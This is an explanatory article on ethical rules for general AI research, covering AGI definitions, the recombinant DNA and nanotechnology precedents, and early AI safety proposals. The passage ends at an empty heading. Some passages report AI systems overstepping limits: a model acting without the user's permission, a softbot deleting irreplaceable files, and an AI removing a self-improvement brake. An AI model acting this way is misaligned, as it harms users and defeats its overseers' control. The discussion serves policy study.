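# Ethical rules for research on general AI

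## What general AI research is and what rules for it would cover

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can, across fields. A small, unfashionable group of researchers once pursued it, and it is now the stated goal of several of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company that trains the most capable models of its time is called a frontier developer.

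Since the 1980s, researchers, professional societies, conferences and companies have proposed ethical rules for research on general AI. The rules cover what researchers should not build, what precautions experiments need, and when to stop. Some concern systems that copy themselves or design their own successors, because the effects of a mistake with such a system might spread beyond the laboratory.

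### A term without an agreed meaning

The definition above is rough, and there is no agreement on a sharper one. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to documents reported by The Information and recounted in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Notes from the Circus), the company's 2023 agreement with Microsoft said AGI would arrive when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the term for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

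These differences became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, also said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition or a test. The field has no generally accepted test. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a benchmark on which Astra had just set a record, said it was not claiming that the model was AGI, according to Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026). Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had already announced AGI's arrival in 2023, because the language models of that time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers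 who pioneered the term, still does not call today's systems AGI, because he thinks they need far too much text and computing power.

If, in 2020, a professional body had forbidden its members to build AGI, they would have broken the rule in 2023, in September 2026, or not at all so far, depending on the definition of AGI.

More evidence about what AI models can do may not settle what counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that AGI is a contested concept, which rival parties define to their own advantage while knowing that others define it differently. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, people largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether that counted as AGI. Many of the definitions also come from AI companies, which have a conflict of interest. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes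 that each company's definition tends to follow the strengths of its own best model. If rule-makers adopt one of these definitions, they let a company they are regulating decide when the rule applies.

People also use the word "superintelligence" inconsistently. Genewein and colleagues reserve it for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the word to any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to what Genewein and colleagues call plain AGI. A week later President Trump ordered US agencies to replace "artificial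 intelligence" with "super intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term has the same statutory definition as the old one, so for now it presumably covers even simple systems such as spam filters. The order also requires a draft of a new federal definition within 60 days. If Congress adopted one, the reach of every law that relies on the current definition could change, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What’s In A Name?* (2026).

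Laws already in force have a similar gap. They mostly refer to general-purpose AI, a looser category that includes today's chatbots. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that 58 percent of the legal and policy instruments in its sample impose provisions on general-purpose AI without defining it. Five of the twenty binding instruments define it. The European Union and South Korea include numerical thresholds in their definitions, but the thresholds differ. A model that falls between them counts as a systemic risk in the EU but is outside South Korea's definition.

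A rule-maker can avoid much of this by naming a specific ability instead of general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues for this approach because dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion may appear before AGI, however it is defined, and because the leading companies already tie their safeguards to such abilities. Such a rule can be applied without deciding what general intelligence is, but someone has to measure the ability.

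### Rules for researchers, machines and products

The most famous rules for AI are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his stories of the 1940s. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being. Engineers must build the robot to obey these laws, whereas research rules restrict what the engineers themselves may do. A research rule might forbid an experiment, or forbid running it on a machine with an internet connection. Such a rule still applies when the machine does not follow its instructions or has not learned them yet. It matters most during training, when nobody can be sure that the machine has learned its built-in rules.

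Product rules bind a company once it sells a system or puts it to use. The EU's AI Act of 2024 consists largely of such rules. Article 2(8), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, exempts research, testing and development until somebody places the system on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) also exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research.

A model can do harm before anyone decides to release it. During late-stage training of Claude Opus 4.6, its 2026 model, Anthropic gave staff several snapshots for provisional use, and uptake broadened over time, according to Pistillo (2025) in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. A snapshot with permission to run code could delete files or reach into a system outside its task. Nothing of the kind seems to have happened with those snapshots, but OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests in which the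 model sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission, according to Infobae.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that a company uses only in-house. Pistillo argues that in-house use can count as "putting into service", which would bring such models under the Act, and that the Act's exemption for science is narrow and does not cover research aimed at a product. Even on his reading, some or all of the training happens too early for the Act to apply. California's SB 53 is clearer, requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their own models.

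The AI Act has only one sentence on how to conduct the research it exempts. Under Recital 25, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, researchers should follow "recognised ethical and professional standards for scientific research". For general AI, this leaves the profession to work out the ethical rules itself.

### What ethics review leaves out

An institutional review board is a committee that must approve certain scientific studies before they begin, to protect the people who take part. A board will review an experiment in which volunteers chat with a model and then answer questions about their mood, but it has no reason to review the model's training, which usually has no participants. The US federal regulation on human subjects also tells boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, and those effects are the main worry with general AI.

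The political philosopher Rob Reich said in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), that biomedical researchers face ethics committees, review boards and drug regulators, while an AI scientist can typically train a model, deploy it and share it with anyone without asking a board. He thought the field's professional ethics were immature and compared AI science to a late-stage teenager.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, where Reich was an associate director, began requiring grant applicants to go through an Ethics and Society Review. A panel from fields such as anthropology, medicine and philosophy considers each project's wider effects. This answers the objection that ethics review considers only the people who take part in a study. But the panel can influence only researchers who want a grant, and a company that pays for its own training runs has no reason to apply.

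### Self-replication, self-improvement and runaway systems

Self-replication means an AI system makes a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means AI builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn, with people doing less of the work each time. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that companies use the term more loosely, for anything from some AI feedback to full autonomy. A runaway system is one that its makers can no longer stop from spreading or becoming more capable.

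People often run these together. The Asilomar AI Principles, which a conference of researchers produced in 2017, name self-improvement and self-replication in the same phrase, and *Several Issues Regarding Data Governance in AGI* (2025) takes that phrase as a practical definition of AGI. But each can occur alone:

- An agent in a sealed test network copies its own files to a second machine and starts them there. Staff wipe both machines. The system has replicated, but a digital copy is exact, so the copy is no cleverer than the original, and nobody lost control.
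- Anthropic says that its model Claude now leads 26 percent of the company's model research and development, under human supervision. That is at least a partial form of RSI. It does not require Claude to copy itself anywhere, and the staff can still halt the work.
- A developer publishes a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained system, and thousands of people download it. The developer cannot call it back. The system has run away in the sense of spread, although people did all the copying and the model never improves.

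So a ban on self-replication would leave the second and third cases untouched.

The fear that self-improvement would run away goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. His argument of 1965, which Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, has three steps:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
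2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
3. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The second step follows more or less from the definition. The third also assumes that machines get better at making improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to make. In a simple model, the ability A of the best system grows at the rate dA/dt = cA^p, where c is a positive constant and p measures how strongly present ability speeds up further progress. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is 2, the solution is A(t) = A₀/(1 − cA₀t), where A₀ is the starting ability, and A reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(cA₀). If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as ability rises, and the explosion Good described does not happen.

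Much of the dispute over Good's argument is about p and how long it would stay high. Genewein and colleagues discuss hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in finite time, and call it a strong assumption that such growth would last. In finite systems, frictions usually slow growth so that it follows an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where the frictions would set in for automated AI research.

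Salvaggio doubts that AI systems can improve themselves in a closed loop. A system that improves itself needs a way to identify which changes are improvements. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, but there is no such check for choosing a research question or recognising that an approach has failed. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents managed the engineering but failed at the judgement. This is decent evidence against a closed loop in the models of mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about later models.

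### Kinds of rule, from weakest to strongest

A rule changes conduct when people can detect a breach, someone acts on it, and the offender loses something as a result. The kinds of rule proposed for AI research differ mainly in how far they meet these conditions.

| Kind of rule | What it is | Test for a breach | Enforcer and sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | A general statement of what people should do | None | None beyond criticism |
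| Code of ethics | Written duties that a professional body, conference or employer asks its members to follow | A committee compares conduct with the text | The body can expel a member, reject a paper or dismiss an employee |
| Norm | A rule that people in a field in fact expect one another to follow, written or not | Colleagues' shared judgement | Colleagues can shun the offender and journals can refuse the work |
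| Capability threshold | A measured level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop | An evaluation with a pass mark | Usually the developer, which can delay its own model |
| Red line | A capability or act that is off limits whatever its benefits | A description on which outsiders would agree | Needs someone with access and the power to halt the work |
| Moratorium | An agreed temporary stop to a kind of research | Knowledge of who is doing the research, and a condition for resuming | The parties, their funders or a government |
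| Law | A duty that a state imposes | A statutory definition | Regulators and courts, with fines or prison |

The order is only approximate. A norm can be harsher than any written code. Biomedical researchers agreed on a moratorium on using the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human eggs, sperm and embryos, and a few years later one researcher edited embryos anyway. By Reich's account in the Stanford HAI interview, other scientists ostracised him, no journal would publish his articles, and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him. In Reich's experience, almost no one can name an AI scientist who lost their standing in the field because of a model they built. Conversely, an official instrument can have no force over private parties. Arnold & Porter note that Trump's order on "super intelligence" has no penalty or enforcement provision.

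Capability thresholds usually appear in a safety framework, a company's published policy that ties them to safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at Anthropic, as quoted by Pistillo. That is far more definite than "AGI", but Anthropic both sets the threshold and judges whether its models meet it. The Sanders and Casar bill would create a cabinet-level agency to enforce the ban, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators, but enforcement would depend on a vaguer test, whether a system matches human performance across a broad range of tasks.

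Many of the proposals since the 1980s aim at preemptive norms, which a field adopts before the system or harm they concern exists. A good test for such a system or harm is especially hard to write because nobody has seen one yet. The cases that follow differ in how they deal with this difficulty, and the question to ask of each is who imposes the rule, who must follow it, and what it requires.

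## Two precedents: recombinant DNA and self-replicating nanotechnology

Biologists in the 1970s and nanotechnologists around 2000 wrote rules for research on things that copy themselves, and did so before those things had harmed anyone. The biologists' rules governed most recombinant DNA research in the United States within two years of the first warning. The nanotechnologists' rules went through at least six drafts, but nobody has built a machine to which they would apply.

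### The 1974 moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In a typical experiment, they cut open a plasmid (a small ring of DNA separate from a bacterium's chromosome), splice in a gene from another species, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, usually *E. coli*. The bacterium copies the foreign gene each time it divides. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange DNA with other bacteria there, so bacteria that escaped from a laboratory might multiply and spread the foreign gene.

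Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was one of the first to face the risks of recombinant DNA. He was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli* and infect laboratory staff. Berg could not be certain his staff were safe, so he held off on the experiment, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a plasmid with genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where the genes worked. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy turned to Berg. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg said he was "really shocked" that other researchers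 were by then planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up.

Eleven scientists signed the resulting letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which appeared in *Science* that July. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already have
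- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria

They wanted researchers to weigh experiments with other animal DNA carefully, but did not ask for a halt to them. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. But a biologist could tell from the two descriptions whether a planned experiment was covered. The signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who had a lot to lose from the restraint they were asking for. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed the moratorium, though this is hard to verify for every laboratory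 in the world. It probably helped compliance that the promised meeting was only seven months away.

### Matching containment to risk

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 scientists attended, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume under safeguards. AI researchers met at the same centre in 2017 to agree on their own principles.

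Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the method. A researcher first estimates how much harm the new organism could do if it escaped, on a scale from minimal to high, and then chooses containment to match. The standards start strict and change as evidence comes in. Containment is of two kinds:

- **Physical containment** keeps the organism in the room. At the lowest level this means laboratory coats and no eating at the bench. At the highest it means air locks, lower air pressure than outside, and a shower on the way out.
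- **Biological containment** keeps the organism from living anywhere else. Researchers use weakened bacteria that cannot survive in nature, and plasmids or viruses that cannot move to other hosts.

Berg and colleagues expected biological containment to contribute most to safety. A weakened bacterium remains weak even if someone drops the flask, so this method depends less on staff following procedures than an air lock does. They also said that researchers must test the weakened strains rigorously before relying on them.

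The statement conceded that its risk estimates were partly guesswork. For instance, it ranked DNA from warm-blooded animals as more dangerous than DNA from most other sources because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits under any containment then available.

### The NIH guidelines

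In June 1976 the NIH turned this method into detailed rules. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment for *E. coli*, EK1 to EK3. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which does not usually settle in the human bowel. EK2 was a strain weakened until no more than about one in 100 million cells would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm the weakness in animal tests.

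The requirements for experiments with random fragments of an organism's DNA show how the two kinds of containment worked together:

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Embryos of cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

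The EK2 limit also shows why scale mattered. If n bacteria escape and a fraction s survive, the expected number of survivors is ns. At the EK2 limit, s is 10⁻⁸, so a laboratory accident that released a thousand bacteria would leave an expected 0.00001 survivors, or one survivor in 100,000 such accidents. Ten litres of dense culture, at roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, contains 10¹³ bacteria. If all of them escaped, about 100,000 would survive. The guidelines limited cultures of organisms known to make harmful products to ten litres, unless the NIH committee granted an exception.

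These rules constrained research in practice. By January 1977 the NIH had certified a few EK2 systems but no EK3 system, so researchers could clone random primate DNA only in the small number of P4 laboratories. This gave anyone who wanted to do more a reason to develop a safer bacterium. The rules also banned six classes of experiment, including any deliberate release into the environment, whereas the British rules of the same year banned none.

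The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research did not have the force of law, but they bound the agency's own laboratories, grantees and contractors from the day of their release (National Institutes of Health, 1976). Grant applicants had to estimate the hazard, describe the containment, and attach a certificate that their institution had suitable facilities. The reviewers who judged the science also judged the containment. Because the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, most of the field risked losing its funding by breaking the rules.

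Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for their own grantees. Private companies could ignore them, but most complied, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). In 1977 and 1978 members of Congress introduced bills that ranged from a total moratorium to licences for laboratories. Two bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor. Congress also took no action on a later bill that would only have required researchers not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work. Some states and cities passed their own rules.

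### Why the rules were loosened

The guidelines had to be reviewed at least once a year. By 1978 the NIH had concluded that they were stricter than necessary, and it issued a revised version with a formal procedure for further changes. The NIH lowered the containment levels twice in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted research with *E. coli* K-12, the strain that about 80 percent of studies used.

David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped to organise Asilomar, wanted to go further. In April 1981 he and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code and abolishing all penalties. The NIH's advisory committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for Susan Gottesman's plan, which kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

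The biologists' alarm was reasonable in 1974, even though experience later suggested that the dangers were minimal, as many of them had expected. Nobody could have known that at the time, and a moratorium of a few months followed by adjustable rules let them find out with fairly little disruption. The lack of a disaster cannot show whether containment prevented one. But the episode does show that a preemptive norm need not be permanent, provided that researchers can gather evidence on the danger safely. Biologists could study how a harmless strain survived, in the gut or elsewhere, without first building a dangerous one.

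### Who decided, and what they left out

The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* notes that the meeting's broader implications remain controversial. One objection is that the scientists who wanted to do the experiments also estimated the risks and decided when the moratorium should end. The first NIH committee consisted almost entirely of scientists and included David Hogness, who had signed the 1974 letter.

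The NIH did consult more widely before it acted, holding public meetings and bringing in advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. Its rules were stricter than those the scientists had recommended at Asilomar, which is hard to explain as simple self-dealing. In December 1978 it added 14 members to the committee, six of them non-biologists. But by then biologists had designed the basic system, and outsiders were mostly adjusting it.

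Another objection is that the scientists reduced an ethical question to one of laboratory safety. The Asilomar statement covers accidental harm to staff, the public, and other species, but does not discuss biological weapons or whether people should alter human genes. The narrow scope may have been necessary for agreement, because microbiologists could agree in four days on how to contain a bacterium but would probably have agreed on very little about human heredity.

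The question of weapons came up again in June 1982, when the NIH committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop them because the 1972 international convention already covered such work. This was a reasonable position on jurisdiction, but it did little to address safety. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, says that countries were violating the convention on a massive scale almost from the start. However, a government willing to break a treaty would probably not have obeyed the conditions of an American research grant either.

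### Rules for machines that nobody had built

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which tiny machines would put molecules exactly where a program specifies. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In it, he warned that artificial replicators might outcompete real bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario that became known as "grey goo". GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* excludes existing products such as carbon nanotubes from the category because they do not allow programmable manufacturing of large objects.

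The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes molecular nanotechnology, held a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999 to draft guidelines. The twelve participants, including Drexler, took the NIH guidelines as evidence that preparing in advance can work, and hoped that organisations sponsoring nanotechnology research would adopt theirs. The institute published a version for open review in 2000, and Neil Jacobstein produced the sixth draft in 2006.

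Jacobstein defines an autonomous replicator as a device that carries all the machinery needed to build another device like itself, the instructions for doing so, and the means to read them. Three of the technical rules apply to such devices.

**A replicator must not be able to copy itself in an uncontrolled environment.** It may work in a sealed factory, but a design that could copy itself in nature, for example by feeding on plants, would break this rule. The other two rules are mostly ways to ensure that this one holds.

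**Dependence on an artificial supply.** The machine needs something that exists only where people provide it, which might be an artificial "vitamin", a material or fuel not found in nature. If each copy needs an amount v and the operators supply V in total, there can never be more than V/v copies. Alternatively, the machine has no instructions of its own and builds only while it receives a broadcast, so the operators can stop it by switching off the transmitter. Freitas and Merkle argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that these two designs almost eliminate the chance of replication outside a highly artificial setting. NIH's weakened bacteria relied partly on the same idea, since one way to weaken a strain was to give it special nutritional needs.

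**No capacity to evolve.** A replicator that makes small copying errors might eventually produce a version that no longer needs its vitamin, and that version would spread. The 2004 edition of the Foresight Institute's guidelines therefore suggests storing the blueprint in an encoded form in which any copying error scrambles the decoded instructions. Natural selection can act on bacteria because a mutated bacterium often still works, slightly differently, whereas a machine with a scrambled blueprint should fail.

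The rules are carefully engineered, and the third addresses a real weakness in the second. But they set no numerical limit like EK2's one in 100 million. The 2004 edition has developers score their own compliance from 0 to 5 but doesn't specify what would earn a 3. Doing much better would have been difficult because there was no device to measure.

### Joy's case for giving up the research

While the workshop's participants were still debating whether their draft was ready to publish, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued that guidelines would not be enough. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) grouped robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because their products might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy also expected that small groups would be able to misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and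 large facilities that nuclear weapons require. He concluded that people should relinquish the most dangerous research and accept limits on the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. A related argument in the Foresight guidelines is that if a ban were 99.99 percent effective, the remaining 0.01 percent would develop the technology anyway, and law-abiding countries would fall behind. Jacobstein agrees with Joy that the raw materials would be easy to get, since the machines could be made of carbon. Joy sees this as a reason to stop before the knowledge exists, but Jacobstein uses it to argue that a ban would fail.

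The 99.99 percent argument is weaker than it looks because somebody who ignores a ban will also ignore the guidelines, including their rule about vitamins. Jacobstein admits that a determined adversary could get around most built-in controls, and proposes that responsible developers build an "immune system" to detect and disable hostile replicators. The disagreement is partly about whether such a defence could work, and nobody could test that. Joy nevertheless joined a session on the guidelines in May 2000 and suggested using insurance requirements to give developers a financial reason to comply.

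### Manufacturing without replicators

Joy and the Foresight group had both assumed that replicators might be worth building. In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler challenged this in their paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". It argued, as Drexler (2004) summarises in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that do not replicate themselves. Drexler also complained that talk of grey goo had distracted people from more serious issues.

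A free-living replicator has to carry a complete factory, its own blueprint and a way to find fuel in a microscopic body. A manufacturer could instead fix many specialised tools in place, as on an assembly line, and have them join small parts into larger ones. The tools could still make more tools, so production could grow quickly, but no single machine could copy itself. Jacobstein compares a machine taken out of such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket, since it would stop working.

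If this is right, a ban on free-living replicators would cost manufacturers almost nothing, and the usual conflict between safety and profit would mostly disappear. Under the 2004 guidelines, developers should therefore use no self-replicating machines in manufacturing and avoid them elsewhere except in approved and controlled circumstances. The argument does not apply to anyone who wants a replicator as a weapon. Jacobstein also allows for replicating systems with built-in controls in medicine and environmental monitoring.

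### Why only one set of rules took hold

In 1974, relatively few laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments, and a committee of eleven could include several of the people who had invented the technique. Most American researchers depended on one funder, whereas AI companies can pay for their own training runs. The danger was also physical, since a bacterium had to escape the laboratory and then survive outside it. Researchers could put barriers at both points and measure how well they worked.

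The Foresight group also had a barrier, but only on paper. It had no grants to withhold, and Jacobstein acknowledges that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation of industry "made acceptance difficult". He still hoped in 2006 that later versions of the rules might become specific enough to enforce by law, with inspections and penalties. The rules have never been tested because there are no replicators to inspect, so nobody knows whether a developer who had one would follow them.

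## Early proposals from AI researchers, 1986 to 2014

The people who proposed rules for general AI between the 1980s and 2014 had nothing like the NIH's power to enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. Most of their colleagues also didn't expect to build general AI any time soon.

### LaChat's experiment on a person

In late 1985 Colby, in *Reloading a Human Memory*, told readers of *AI Magazine* that it would be naive to expect the public not to want to scrutinise, regulate and even constrain their work. Colby expected people to ask whether AI researchers should be doing it at all. Michael LaChat, who taught at a Methodist theological school in Ohio, took up a version of that question in the magazine the next summer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (1986), he asked whether it would be immoral to build a machine that counts as a person. He was interested in what the experiment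 would do to the machine, whereas earlier writers had mostly considered what AI would do to society.

He thought such a machine was possible in principle. His students' firmest objections assumed a soul or substance separate from the brain, for which he saw no evidence. He would use the Turing test to decide whether a machine had become a person. In this test, a questioner talks with a human and a machine without seeing them and tries to tell which is which.

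LaChat then applied the rules of medical research. Since the Nuremberg trials of Nazi doctors, medical codes have generally put the duty not to harm a subject above the benefit to society. They presume against non-therapeutic experiments, which are not for the subject's own good. Building a person cannot be therapeutic in the usual sense, because no patient exists beforehand. The machine's only benefit would be conscious life, and nobody could promise that its life would be good. He therefore called the experiment "prima facie immoral", meaning wrong unless there is a strong enough reason for it.

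Parents also create people without knowing how their lives will go. LaChat replied that parents can draw on long experience of what harms a fetus, whereas AI researchers had almost no such experience with AI, and that humanity needs children to survive but does not need AI. The point about experience is stronger, because humanity would also survive if any particular couple had no children, yet few people think that makes it immoral for them to have a child.

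Researchers could not easily get the experience they lacked, either. A machine might need to feel pain or emotion to become a person, and LaChat thought trial and error was probably the only way to find out. But building a capacity for pain would seem to involve causing pain. The biologists of the 1970s had an easier problem because they could test a harmless strain first.

LaChat did allow that the experiment might be legitimate if its designers could guarantee in advance the conditions of a sound birth, including the rights that human beings have. He went through the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found the ban on slavery hard to satisfy, since servitude seemed to be the whole purpose of robotics. He compared designing a person-like robot for a single task to engineering a baby without arms to make it a great soccer player.

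LaChat's argument gives a laboratory a reason to stop but no way to tell when it should. The Turing test can identify a person only after someone has built one, and LaChat conceded that consciousness might emerge unexpectedly from a sufficiently complex system.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger avoided some of this difficulty in 2021 by calling for a moratorium on research that risks artificial suffering, because a risk can exist before anyone knows whether a machine suffers. In 2025, Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas proposed principles for research on AI consciousness. Principles require less of researchers than a moratorium does, so laboratories can adopt them more easily.

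### A safety law for software agents

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington studied "softbots", programs that carry out instructions on a computer, and worried that they could harm users. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), they imagined a user who tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90 percent. The softbot does so by deleting irreplaceable files that it has not backed up.

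They proposed two kinds of constraint. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its instruction, and W₁ to Wₙ the states after each of its n actions. For a condition C, such as "this file has a backup on tape":

- **dont-disturb(C)** means that if C is true in W₀, it must also be true in every state from W₁ to Wₙ.
- **restore(C)** means that if C is true in W₀, it must be true again in Wₙ, unless the user's goal requires otherwise.

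A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's orders, and the user's orders override a restore constraint. Before adding an action to its plan, the softbot checks whether the action would violate a dont-disturb constraint. If deleting a file would violate one, the softbot can copy the file to tape first or look for another way to free up space. If there is no safe way to carry out the order, it refuses.

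The method is precise partly because it makes strong assumptions. The agent must have complete and correct information about the initial state, nothing else may change the world while it works, and every action must have a predictable result. Someone must also specify each kind of harm beforehand. The constraints only stop the agent from making things worse. If strangers can already read a private file, the agent may leave it that way, although Asimov's First Law also forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction.

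These rules govern software, but the paper's subtitle, "a call to arms", was aimed at researchers. Weld and Etzioni wanted a credible and computationally practical way to make agents obey the First Law before anyone released them. This requirement would restrict the release of agents but not laboratory research. They also predicted that society would reject autonomous agents that lacked credible safeguards. That prediction looks too optimistic now that companies sell agents with no comparable guarantee.

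### Yudkowsky's brake on self-improvement

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) considered systems that rewrite their own code. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published this near-book-length work as background to a shorter set of guidelines. "Friendly AI" meant AI that would benefit people and not harm them, even after improving itself far beyond human ability.

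Yudkowsky worried that an AI might be able to improve itself rapidly before it was safe. That ability depends on its computing power and its skill at rewriting code, and neither depends on how well its programmers have taught it to be Friendly. He proposed a "controlled ascent", in which the system slows its self-improvement until the programmers catch up.

The simplest version is a counter. Suppose a system normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day. The counter goes up by one with each improvement, and the programmers reset it to zero after inspecting the system. If the count reaches 50,000, the system stops trying to improve itself and alerts the staff. If the count still reaches 51,000, the system saves its work and shuts down. Without an inspection, the count would reach 50,000 in 50 days at the normal rate, but in five hours at 10,000 improvements an hour. The software checks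 the count after every improvement because a fast system might make a great many improvements between hourly checks.

Yudkowsky wanted every recursively self-improving system, however primitive, to have this feature. It would take little effort to add, and he thought it would be useful even without a takeoff, since programmers who leave a system running overnight don't want to find it changed beyond recognition in the morning.

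He called it a makeshift safeguard. It counts improvements but doesn't measure their size, so a system might become dangerous within its first 50,000 improvements. An AI that could read its own code might also remove the safeguard, perhaps mistaking it for a bug. Beyond a certain level of ability, the safeguard would work only if the AI agreed that waiting was a good idea. The nanotechnologists had a similar problem with their artificial vitamin.

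Yudkowsky did not want governments to enforce any of this. He wrote that an inspector could fairly easily check whether a replicator had the encrypted blueprint that the Foresight Institute recommended, but not whether an AI's programmers had deceived themselves about the values they were teaching it. He compared a law on Friendliness to a law requiring well-organised code, under which programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked organised. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge a project as a whole, and trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers. He also rejected Joy's proposal to relinquish the research, because he thought some country or group would continue it.

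The verification argument is a good objection to a law that requires Friendliness in general, but not to one that requires the counter, because an inspector could test the counter in an afternoon.

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard thought the Singularity Institute was wrong to rely on researchers, because he expected corporations and governments to choose the values of the largest AIs. The most powerful systems would run on five-billion-dollar computers belonging to wealthy organisations, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He called for government regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules. He also complained that the guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous standards, so an organisation could interpret them to suit itself.

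Hibbard has so far been right about who would own the machines. But the agency he proposed would have needed the rigorous standards he found missing from the guidelines. The institute asked him to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did, so the two sides ended up arguing about a specific text.

### Better odds, bans and review boards

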